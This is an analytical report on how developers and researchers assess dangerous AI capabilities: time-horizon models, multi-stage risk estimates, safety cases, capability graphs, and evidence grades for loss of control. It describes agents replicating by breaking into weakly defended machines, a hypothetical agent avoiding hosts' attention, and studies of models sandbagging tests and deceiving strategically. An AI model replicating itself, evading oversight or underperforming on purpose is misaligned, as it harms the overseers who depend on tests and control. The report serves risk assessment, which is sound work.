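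| OpenAI's agents, October 2026 | 46% at 2–4 hours | 21% at 4–8 hours | 35% at 4–8 hours |

The errors follow a pattern. Agents do worse than the model predicts on short tasks and better on long ones. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rate change as a task goes on:

P(success) = (½)^((t/T)^κ)

This is Ord's original constant-hazard model when κ is 1, but the hazard rate falls with time when κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that this evidence overturned the constant-hazard hypothesis.

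The change matters for dangerous capabilities because an attacker may accept an unreliable agent. On a task eight times as long as its 50 percent horizon, an agent has a 0.4 percent chance of success under a constant hazard rate, but a 9 percent chance if κ is 0.6. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 4 percent under the constant rate and 61 percent if κ is 0.6.

It is less clear why the hazard rate falls. Agents that get through the early part of a task may have understood it, and may be good at fixing later mistakes. But the same pattern would appear if some tasks were easier than others, as Ord pointed out in his first paper. Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour on half the tasks and a 10 percent chance on the other half. It succeeds at 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 41 percent of two-hour tasks, even though its hazard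 rate never changes within any task. If its chance were 50 percent per hour on every task, it would succeed at only 25 percent of two-hour tasks. METR's finding that GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others of similar length supports this explanation. So do OpenAI's results, where agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. If the explanation is right, the average curve is a poor guide to any particular dangerous task, which may be one of the easier or harder ones.

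We also can't tell from the data which curve to use at the extremes. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI models and METR's logistic curve fitted better for another seven. Yet Ord notes that the 99 percent horizon is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's.

Even the 50 percent horizon has become hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the hazard rate is constant, a 12-hour horizon implies a 31 percent chance that Opus 4.6 completes The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour attack on a simulated company. The two ends of the interval imply 7 and 81 percent. Opus 4.6 never completed the attack in AISI's tests. METR's tasks are mostly ordinary software work, so a horizon measured on them may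 not hold for an attack.

In May 2026, METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Its update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and still found exponential improvement on some capabilities. Models were weaker where success required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. A task that requires such judgement may be out of a model's reach even if it is shorter than the model's time horizon.

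### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to multiply the probabilities of the stages in an argument about AI. It estimates the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, a catastrophe of which dangerous capabilities are only one part. The probability of each premise assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

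| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have powerful abilities, make plans and understand what power would let them do | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
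| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Small changes to the premises' probabilities are enough to produce an increase of that size. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives 12 percent, and subtracting ten from each gives 2 percent.

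Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, considers this kind of calculation prone to the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a very small number. The result tends to be too low for three reasons. People don't fully imagine what the world would be like if the earlier stages had happened, they are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100 percent, and they forget that the event could happen without some of the stages. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. A 50 percent chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2 percent chance overall. Trump won the nomination. That alone doesn't prove the estimate was unreasonable, but surviving five stages would have given people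 reason to doubt him less, so 50 percent was probably too low for the sixth.

Carlsmith took these objections seriously. He used conditional probabilities throughout and conceded that his total was a lower bound, because a catastrophe could occur without all six premises. For example, someone might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again reached about 5 percent. He acknowledged that this was a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and tried to keep his answers consistent.

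He replies that using fewer stages has dangers too. An argument with one or two premises can hide how many conditions must hold for its conclusion to be true. Some events do require many steps, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) uses only two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that they will destroy humanity if they do. But it then groups the ways these premises could fail into four kinds, such as a scientific barrier or a ban on research. Humanity is destroyed only if none of the four happens, so this short argument still contains a chain of conditions.

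Yudkowsky is right about the errors, but they are errors in choosing the numbers, and an author can check for them. One check is to split a stage in two. If a 65 percent stage consists of two equally likely steps, each should get about 81 percent, since 0.81 × 0.81 is roughly 0.65. An author who gives each step 65 percent has lowered the total by about a third just by listing the steps separately.

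### One forecast, wrong in both directions

Suppose an assessor wants the probability that, by the end of next year, some AI agent will set up a copy of itself and keep it running for a month. All the figures here are invented. The assessor thinks of an agent that pays its way, and considers each stage separately:

| Stage | Considered separately | Given the earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| Earns enough money | 40% | 40% |
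| Rents a machine | 50% | 90% |
| Installs a working copy | 50% | 80% |
| Keeps it running for a month | 30% | 50% |
| All four | 3% | 14% |

The second column is higher because an agent that can run a small business is probably also good at renting machines and installing software. Both columns can still describe the same beliefs, because someone can think that half of all agents could rent a machine and that nine-tenths of the agents able to earn money could rent one.

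The assessor has also left out agents that break into machines. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that one of these succeeds if the paying agents fail. The total is then 14 percent plus a tenth of the remaining 86 percent, or about 23 percent, which is more than seven times the first estimate.

Conditioning doesn't always raise an estimate. If advertising alerts hosts, the chance of lasting a month might be 10 percent instead of 50. The estimate for the paying pathway would then fall back to about 3 percent.

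Suppose a colleague writes a story instead. An agent opens a translation business, finds steady customers among small exporters, rents machines from a cheap host that doesn't check who its customers are, and answers its own customers only at night to avoid attention. Readers find the story convincing and give it a 35 percent chance. But the story is one version of the paying pathway, which has a 14 percent chance in total. If translation accounts for a fifth of the ways an agent might pay its way, the story can't be more than about 3 percent likely. The details about exporters and working at night make it less likely still.

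The readers have committed the conjunction fallacy, which means judging a combination of events more likely than one of the events by itself. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1983. In one of their studies, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group estimated the probability of a break in relations for any reason, and gave a lower figure. The invasion made the break easier to imagine, but adding it to the prediction could only lower the probability.

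Stories and lists of stages therefore tend to mislead in opposite directions, but averaging them still isn't safe. A story can help find a pathway missing from the list, or a conflict between stages that the list doesn't show. The story's probability should then come from the stages. Carlsmith had a similar worry about his own argument, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go."

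### Risk models in practice

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries have long used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of rare accidents. They trace the sequences of events that could, for example, damage a reactor core, and combine the failure rates of the parts involved. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain that the method needs changes before it can be used on AI, because a neural network can't be divided into parts with known failure rates the way a power grid can. The network's behaviour may also change with further training or a new release, and it may find a route to harm that the assessor did not trace.

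In one assessment method, assessors estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, rather than as exact probabilities. They trace pathways from a system's capabilities to the harm it might cause in society, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each judgement. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. Writing down the assumptions makes it easier for a critic to find a missing pathway or a stage whose probability wasn't conditioned on the earlier stages.

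Broad probability bands avoid false precision, but multiplying them can produce a range too wide to be useful. If each of four stages has a probability between 10 and 100 percent, the whole has a probability between 0.01 and 100 percent. An assessor will usually do better to choose one band for the whole pathway, using the stages as reasons, than to multiply the four bands.

Where the stages share causes, analysts can use a Bayesian network, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of conditional probabilities for each effect. The calculation with the strong and weak models is a small network of this kind, with arrows from the model's strength to each of the four components. The network represents the dependence, but the probabilities still have to come from somewhere. When tests can't provide them, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists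 for estimates and for how unsure they are. Adding specialists helps less if they have all read the same papers and talk mainly to each other. Carlsmith noted that the people he most often discussed AI risk with were heavily selected for being worried about it.

Carlsmith's estimate also shows how uncertain such a number can be. His estimate was 5 percent, but entering low and high values for all the premises gave a range of about 1 to 40 percent. His own best guess moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also tried giving each premise a range and having a program draw values at random. This produced a narrower spread, because random draws are seldom low, or high, for every premise at once. But as he pointed out, the method misses some correlations. A person who is too optimistic about one premise may well be too optimistic about the others,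 and in that case the wider range better describes Carlsmith's uncertainty.

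## Ruling a capability out, and acting when it cannot be ruled out

A company about to release an AI model seldom has a reliable estimate of the probability of disaster. Many developers have relied instead on the simpler claim that the model can't do the dangerous thing at all. If that claim is true, nobody needs to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model or how well its safeguards would hold.

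A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries have used them for years. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could use into four kinds and illustrates them with a diamond that a robber might steal. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because the robber is in jail (control), because the robber doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security service vouches for its safety (deference).

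Clymer and colleagues expected developers to begin with the inability argument and to need the other arguments as AI improved. They reasoned that systems able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to replicate at a profit.

### A cyber safety case, claim by claim

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out an inability argument for hacking that developers could fill in with their own evidence. It moves from a broad claim to claims narrow enough to test:

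1. Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This covers both conventional attacks and novel ones.
2. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the model helps someone with technical skills but no security expertise to attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in cybersecurity could.
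3. The developer tests at least the easiest risk models. If the model can't help with those, it is unlikely to help with harder ones.
4. Each risk model gets proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the real thing. Here they are two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding weaknesses in software and one for exploiting them. The pass mark is what an apprentice would score.
5. The developer chooses the test settings. The model may work alone, work with some human oversight, or assist people whose results the testers compare with those of people without it.
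6. In every setting, the results stay below the pass mark, and the developer has evidence that the testers got the model's best performance.

Each step down needs a side-claim to justify it, for example that the list of risk models is complete or that the proxy tasks resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues also record defeaters, reasons a step might fail. One defeater for the fourth step is that a company eager to release a model may choose tasks the model does badly. Another is that skills can interact, so adding up scores on separate tasks may misrepresent what the model can do in a real attack.

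The first step is only partly an inability argument. Conventional and novel attacks together cover every possible attack, but only because "novel" means "not conventional". Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so for these the developer promises to watch for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could arrive before the developer reacts, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. If the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model.

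The third step assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for the model. People usually find renting a computer much easier than breaking into one, because they have bank cards and can pass identity checks. For a model, breaking in may be easier, and Palisade's agents got their machines that way. An assessor who tested only the route that is easiest for people could have missed the one that worked. Testing several routes that depend on different skills is safer.

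A full safety case would cover other dangers besides cyber risks, and the developer would also have to argue that the risks, each acceptable by itself, are acceptable together. Ten risks of 0.1 percent can add up to 1 percent, which may be too much.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as either true or false, although developers will be more confident of some claims than others. Doubts add up in a safety case as they do in a forecast. If a developer is 95 percent sure of each of six steps, its confidence that all six hold could be as low as 70 percent.

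### Capability graphs

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) develops similar arguments about scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The paper describes most tests of dangerous capabilities as a four-step procedure. Testers draw a capability graph, with a node for each capability and an arrow wherever one capability depends on or influences another. They write tasks for the nodes, run the tasks to estimate the probability that the model has each capability, and combine those estimates into a probability for the dangerous capability. In practice, testers usually draw no graph and assign no explicit probabilities.

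The arrows, unlike AND and OR gates, don't distinguish requirements from alternatives, so the assessor has to mark which is which before combining the estimates. If a model has a 5 percent chance of earning money and a 60 percent chance of breaking into a computer, its chance of getting a machine is at most 5 percent if it needs both, but at least 60 percent if either is enough.

Balesni and colleagues list four assumptions behind this method. The graph must include every relevant capability, the tasks must cover the whole graph, the tasks must be realistic, and the testers must get close to the model's best performance. They add that there is no agreed procedure for ensuring the graph is complete. An assessor who leaves out an alternative makes the dangerous capability look harder than it is, which is the more serious mistake in an inability argument. Leaving out a requirement makes it look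 easier.

One remedy is to have someone other than the developer look for the missing alternatives. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators weigh the developer's safety case against a "risk case" written by independent experts. The idea comes from a review of the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The reviewer proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases so that assessors would concentrate on what might fail.

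Occasionally a capability can be ruled out without a test. Balesni and colleagues note that GPT-2, an early language model, can't process audio because it was built to handle only text. This is about as secure as an inability claim gets, but it applies only to GPT-2 by itself. Someone could add a program that turns speech into text, and the combined system could then respond to a recording.

### How large a safety margin has to be

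Clymer and colleagues want developers to show a margin of safety, meaning that the model falls well short of the dangerous capability. Developers need this margin because other people may find better scaffolding or prompts after testing ends. To measure it, testers can give the model easier versions of the dangerous task, or separate components of it. A model that fails even the easier versions has a wide margin.

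The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* argues that small errors start to matter as a model's results approach the threshold. The tests may be slightly unrealistic, the threshold may be slightly too high, or the model may be hiding some of its ability. Any of these could change the verdict on a model that nearly passes, though not on one that fails everything.

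A margin measured in test scores can still disappear quickly. An assessor who saw only the earlier models' 6 percent success rate in Palisade's replication test might have thought the margin was comfortable. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote, reasonably, that the models of the time seemed "utterly incapable" of causing unacceptable outcomes in any environment they might plausibly end up in. About two years later, agents were replicating across weakly defended computers, though not at a profit.

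Expressing the margin in time is therefore more useful. If models have recently needed about eight months to get from the easy version of a task to the hard one, then a model that has just passed the easy version has a margin of roughly eight months, and testing its successors once a year isn't often enough. A model with public weights needs a much larger margin. Its developer can't recall it, so the inability argument has to cover every improvement anyone might make for as long as copies exist.

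### How an inability argument about replication can fail

Clymer and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs, as one proxy for whether it can survive and replicate profitably on the internet. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed this task and concludes that the model can't replicate.

The failed component may not be necessary. A Mechanical Turk account is one way to earn money, and earning money is one way to get a machine, so the failure leaves most pathways open. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, but the alternatives still need to be examined. If the developer had claimed only that the model can't replicate by doing jobs on Mechanical Turk, the test would have been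 good evidence.

The testers may also have failed to get the model's best performance, perhaps because they gave it a clumsy browser or tried only one set of instructions. Clymer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the model (training it further) on examples of people doing the task. If it still can't do the task, the case for inability is much stronger. But fine-tuning can miss an ability too. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that solves physics problems best by running simulations. If testers train it on examples that use only algebra, it may stop running simulations and do worse than before. Similarly, a model that installs software best by writing its own scripts could do worse after training on examples of people clicking through menus.

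A model might even fail on purpose (sandbagging). In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the leading models could do this, but later experiments cast some doubt on that. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven sets of results on strategic deception and counted six as evidence that models can deceive strategically, but judged both studies focused on sandbagging too weak to support a firm conclusion. Fine-tuning also helps against sandbagging, because a model that learns to do the task well on the training examples will probably have difficulty failing similar test questions on purpose.

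The proxy may be harder than the real task, so a model that fails the test may still be able to replicate. The developer can rule out replication from a failed test only if any model able to replicate could also pass the test. A proxy used to rule a capability out should therefore be no harder than the real task, and one used to show that a model has the capability should be no easier. Mechanical Turk is too hard a proxy for ruling out replication if it checks new accounts more strictly than other places where an agent could earn money.

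Bad luck can hide a capability just as a hard test can, because a model that sometimes succeeds may still fail every trial in a short series. To be 95 percent confident that a model's success rate is below 0.1 percent, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a success. That is seldom practical when each run takes hours and costs hundreds of dollars, which is another reason to use easier versions of the task and look for a wide margin.

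Lastly, someone or something else may supply the missing part. A person could open the account in a few minutes and hand over the password. A tool could fill in the form, or another model could do the jobs and send the money. People have already misused combinations of models that were safe separately, and Spera's example with weights and a machine shows why checking each model separately can't prevent this. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers assess each part of a deployed system and then how the parts could interact.

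A model may also get the missing part later. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that keeps learning from its users and, over hundreds of conversations with biology professors, picks up steps it lacked. Balesni and colleagues point out that a person or another AI system could fine-tune a model to carry out a harmful plan that it could never have devised itself.

A better argument would begin with something that every pathway needs. For example, suppose a model needs 1,000 gigabytes of fast memory, and the only machines that large within its reach are in a few hundred well-guarded data centres. The model would face this limit however it earned money. The developer could support the claim with the model's size and a survey of available machines, without guessing what the model would try.

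Even then, somebody might compress the model to a quarter of its size, or divide it among several smaller machines. The model might also install a different one, as some of Palisade's agents did. So the developer could reasonably conclude that the model is unlikely to replicate itself in full outside those data centres until compression improves or large machines become common. This conclusion is much narrower than "the model can't replicate", but a security team could use it to decide which data centres to watch.

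### "We cannot rule it out"

Anthropic has used inability arguments to decide how strongly to protect its models. Its policy requires stricter protections for models that reach certain thresholds of dangerous capability. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models that reach this threshold need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are meant to prevent that kind of misuse and the theft of model weights.

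Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes three conclusions from this process. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so the company released it under the ordinary protections. For Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3. The model had done clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before. Anthropic turned on the stronger protections without having established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

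"We cannot rule it out" means that the company doesn't know that the model lacks the capability. Another month of tests could make the statement false without any change to the model.

The statement is also easy to make true, since a company that runs no tests can't rule out anything. How much an outsider can learn from it depends on how hard the company tried. The same company ruled out the need for ASL-4 in Opus 4, and found that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model tested at about the same time, didn't approach the ASL-3 threshold. Its tests could evidently distinguish some models from others, so its failure to clear Opus 4 was informative. The opposite statement, "we have no evidence that the model can do it", is just as easy to make true, so its value also depends on how hard the company tried.

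Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* presents the decision as a precaution that the company's policy allows. But it also explains that the policy requires the stronger protections whenever the company has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. Anthropic therefore had little choice once it couldn't determine this for Opus 4. The rule puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. This suits a period when models improve quickly because, as Anthropic observes, determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches the threshold. If the company instead had to show that a model was capable before strengthening its protections, it would release the models it was least sure about with the weakest protections while tests were still running.

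By December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved AISI's Zero Energy range, so nobody could sensibly argue that these models were unable to help an attacker. At most, a developer could argue that the models can't defeat an alert security team, which the test didn't include. The rest of the safety case has to depend on safeguards. A developer who relies on safeguards still has to show a kind of inability, namely that neither users nor the model can get around them.

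### Arguments from mere possibility

When nobody can show whether a capability is reachable, people often argue from the bare possibility. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls these mere possibility arguments. They start from the premise that A can lead to B, and conclude that we shouldn't do A if B would be bad (the negative version) or that we should if B would be good (the positive version). Hansson was writing about nanotechnology, whose critics feared self-replicating machines and whose enthusiasts hoped to revive frozen bodies. Each side saw clearly how uncertain the other's predictions were.

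Some of these arguments are sound. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone says, "Don't, it might be loaded." Hansson thinks the visitor should listen, even though there is no reason to believe it is loaded. Arguably there is some reason, since everybody knows pistols are sometimes loaded. The visitor also loses nothing by putting the pistol down, which is rarely true of decisions about technology.

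But anyone can produce as many such arguments as they like. For example, almost any action, or doing nothing, might start a quarrel that ends in a war. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities someone happens to have mentioned, and against choosing the ones that favour a conclusion already reached. He proposes two tests, often called symmetry tests.

The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite result that is at least as plausible and important. For example, someone might argue that nobody should build agents that can repair their own software, because they might lead to copies that nobody can remove. But the same skill might let agents keep the computers of hospitals and power companies in good repair, leaving hostile copies fewer places to run. If the second possibility is as plausible and important as the first, the first can't settle whether to build such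 agents. Hansson notes that if the opposite results are equally important, the test defeats the original argument without proving its opposite.

The test of alternative causes is to ask whether the bad result is just as plausible without the action. Hansson's example is the fear that nanotechnology will widen the gap between rich and poor. Any useful new technology might do that, so it isn't a reason to single out nanotechnology. Only part of the fear about self-repairing agents passes this test. Ordinary computer worms already copy themselves from machine to machine without any AI, so the spread of unwanted software isn't specific to agents. But an agent might notice that a defender had blocked it and try something else, which a simple worm can't do, so the fear about adaptation passes.

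These tests form the third step of a five-step procedure:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Use science to make them more specific, or to refute them.
3. Apply the two symmetry tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. They are more serious if they involve something new, if their effects have no clear limit in space or time, or if they disturb a complex system that is in balance.
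5. Look for a course of action that people will be able to defend in retrospect.

The second step can make the others unnecessary. Hansson's *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* describes the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Particles from space with at least as much energy have always struck the planet without destroying it. For AI agents, the second step would include measuring how long copies survive while someone tries to remove them. Self-repairing agents would do badly at the fourth step whatever the measurements showed, because they are new, could spread without a clear limit, and would act on networks that many other systems depend on.

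Symmetry tests work only when the evidence is equally weak on both sides. Hansson specifies that the opposite possibility must be at least as plausible as the original. Once Palisade had demonstrated replication on weakly defended machines, a critic couldn't cancel that result with an imagined benefit. But Palisade didn't show that copies could survive for years, so an argument about such copies still has to pass the tests.

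### Grading evidence one property at a time

Another way to handle uncertainty is to grade the evidence instead of estimating a probability. Uuk and colleagues did this in October 2026 for loss of control, one of four systemic risks that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to assess. From published accounts of how people might lose control of AI, they identified eight properties that would contribute to it. They then collected 19 studies, which produced 25 ratings because some studies covered more than one property.

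Three authors separately rated each study on whether it measured the property it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They settled differences by majority vote. If a study was insufficient on any of these points, its evidence counted as "speculative". If most of its scores called for caution, it made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on its findings. If most of its scores were reasonable, it made the property highly plausible or highly implausible.

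Goal misgeneralisation means pursuing an unintended goal that happened to produce good results in training. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a system's behaviour is scored. A system has situational awareness if it has information about itself and its circumstances and can use that information.

| Property | Ratings for and against | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More generous scoring |
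|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
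| Self-preservation | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" means that there is some evidence for the property but the evidence has serious limitations. It doesn't mean that the property is unlikely. No study scored well on whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties ever will, because a sufficiently realistic test would be irresponsible.

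They grade each property separately and decline to combine the grades into an estimate for loss of control, because "no validated model specifies how they combine". They also recognise that the properties may reinforce one another, so judging each in isolation could overstate or understate the risk. Keeping the grades separate avoids the common mistake of inferring that the whole is feasible because its parts are.

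They are less careful in their headline, which calls loss of control itself "weakly plausible". They explain that this only summarises the state of the evidence, but it is easy to read as a verdict on loss of control as a whole. It also fits badly with their statement that the threat models treat the properties as necessary contributors. If loss of control required all eight, the evidence for it could hardly be better than the evidence for situational awareness, which they rate weakly implausible. More likely, some of the eight aren't necessary. For instance, a system that never had to persuade anyone could escape its developers' control without being persuasive.

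The verdict on autonomous replication shows another limit of the method. It is "speculative" only because one study of fair quality, RepliBench, counted against the capability and another, which tested fewer but more integrated scenarios, counted for it. Yet the two results are compatible, since a model could copy itself in a simple setting and still fail at the identity checks and cloud accounts in RepliBench. Counting studies for and against a property makes sense when they test the same claim. But one genuine success is enough to show that something can happen under stated conditions, however many other attempts fail.

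The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it doesn't include Palisade's results. Its grades describe the evidence about those models and are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

### When precaution is worth its cost

Uuk and colleagues argue that weak evidence of a catastrophic risk is a reason to look for better evidence, not to dismiss the risk. They reason that a loss of control might be permanent, whereas researchers can strengthen weak evidence. Waiting for proof is a particular problem with AI because tests take time and models improve in the meantime. Hansson quotes two ethicists who go further, holding that if a policy had even a "bare possibility" of leading to a devastating war, we would have to take that possibility seriously, however remote it was.

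A precaution that costs c against a loss of L is worth taking, on average, if it reduces the probability of the loss by more than c/L. Suppose some extra security costs $10 million and the loss would be $50 billion. The security is worth buying if it reduces the probability by more than 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000. This decision doesn't require an exact estimate of the probability, only a judgment that the reduction would exceed that threshold. That judgment may be reasonable after a model has done well on several proxy tasks.

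But knowing only that a harm is possible isn't enough to determine whether the reduction in risk is one in 5,000 or one in 5 trillion. If people treat the loss as infinite, every precaution passes the test, including precautions that contradict each other. In 1969, some people feared that a newly reported substance called polywater would turn all the water on Earth into more of itself, and precautions against it were proposed. Polywater turned out not to exist. Hansson points out that chemists can't prove that no new compound will ever destroy the ozone layer, but banning the synthesis of new chemicals for that reason would also prevent new medicines.

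Hansson also argues that science can justify ignoring a possibility without disproving it. No study can show with certainty that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has never contributed to a case of autism. But autism is no more common in vaccinated people, and nobody has found a plausible way for the vaccine to cause it. Without either kind of evidence, there is no more reason to suspect the vaccine than to suspect strawberry ice cream. An assessor can likewise ask whether an AI capability appears in tests where one would expect it, and whether anyone has described a pathway to it in enough detail to check.

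Precautions can also outlast their reasons. In the early 1980s, many countries banned men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of the supply. Later tests made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but many countries still had one when Hansson wrote in 2020. Hansson's other example, genetic engineering, is less one-sided than he suggests. In July 1974, researchers voluntarily put off certain experiments with modified DNA. They agreed the following February that the dangers were manageable, and resumed work under safeguards. Hansson emphasises that public fear of the technology has persisted for decades. But the pause itself lasted about seven months and ended, as a precaution should, when the researchers had an answer.

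Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 was closer to the researchers' pause than to the blood ban, because it followed specific test results and the company still released the model. The new filters covered a narrow class of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. They added moderately to the cost of running the model and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. The experts Anthropic consulted thought the main danger was help with long projects that need many exchanges, so the filters were meant to stop a user from getting the whole chain of steps, not to block every step or hide individual facts that anyone can look up.

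Anthropic also said it could relax the protections if it found that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. Such a condition is of little use unless someone keeps testing. Once the safeguards are in place and the product is selling, a company has less reason to pay for tests of whether it needed them, so it helps to decide at the start who will run the remaining tests and by when.
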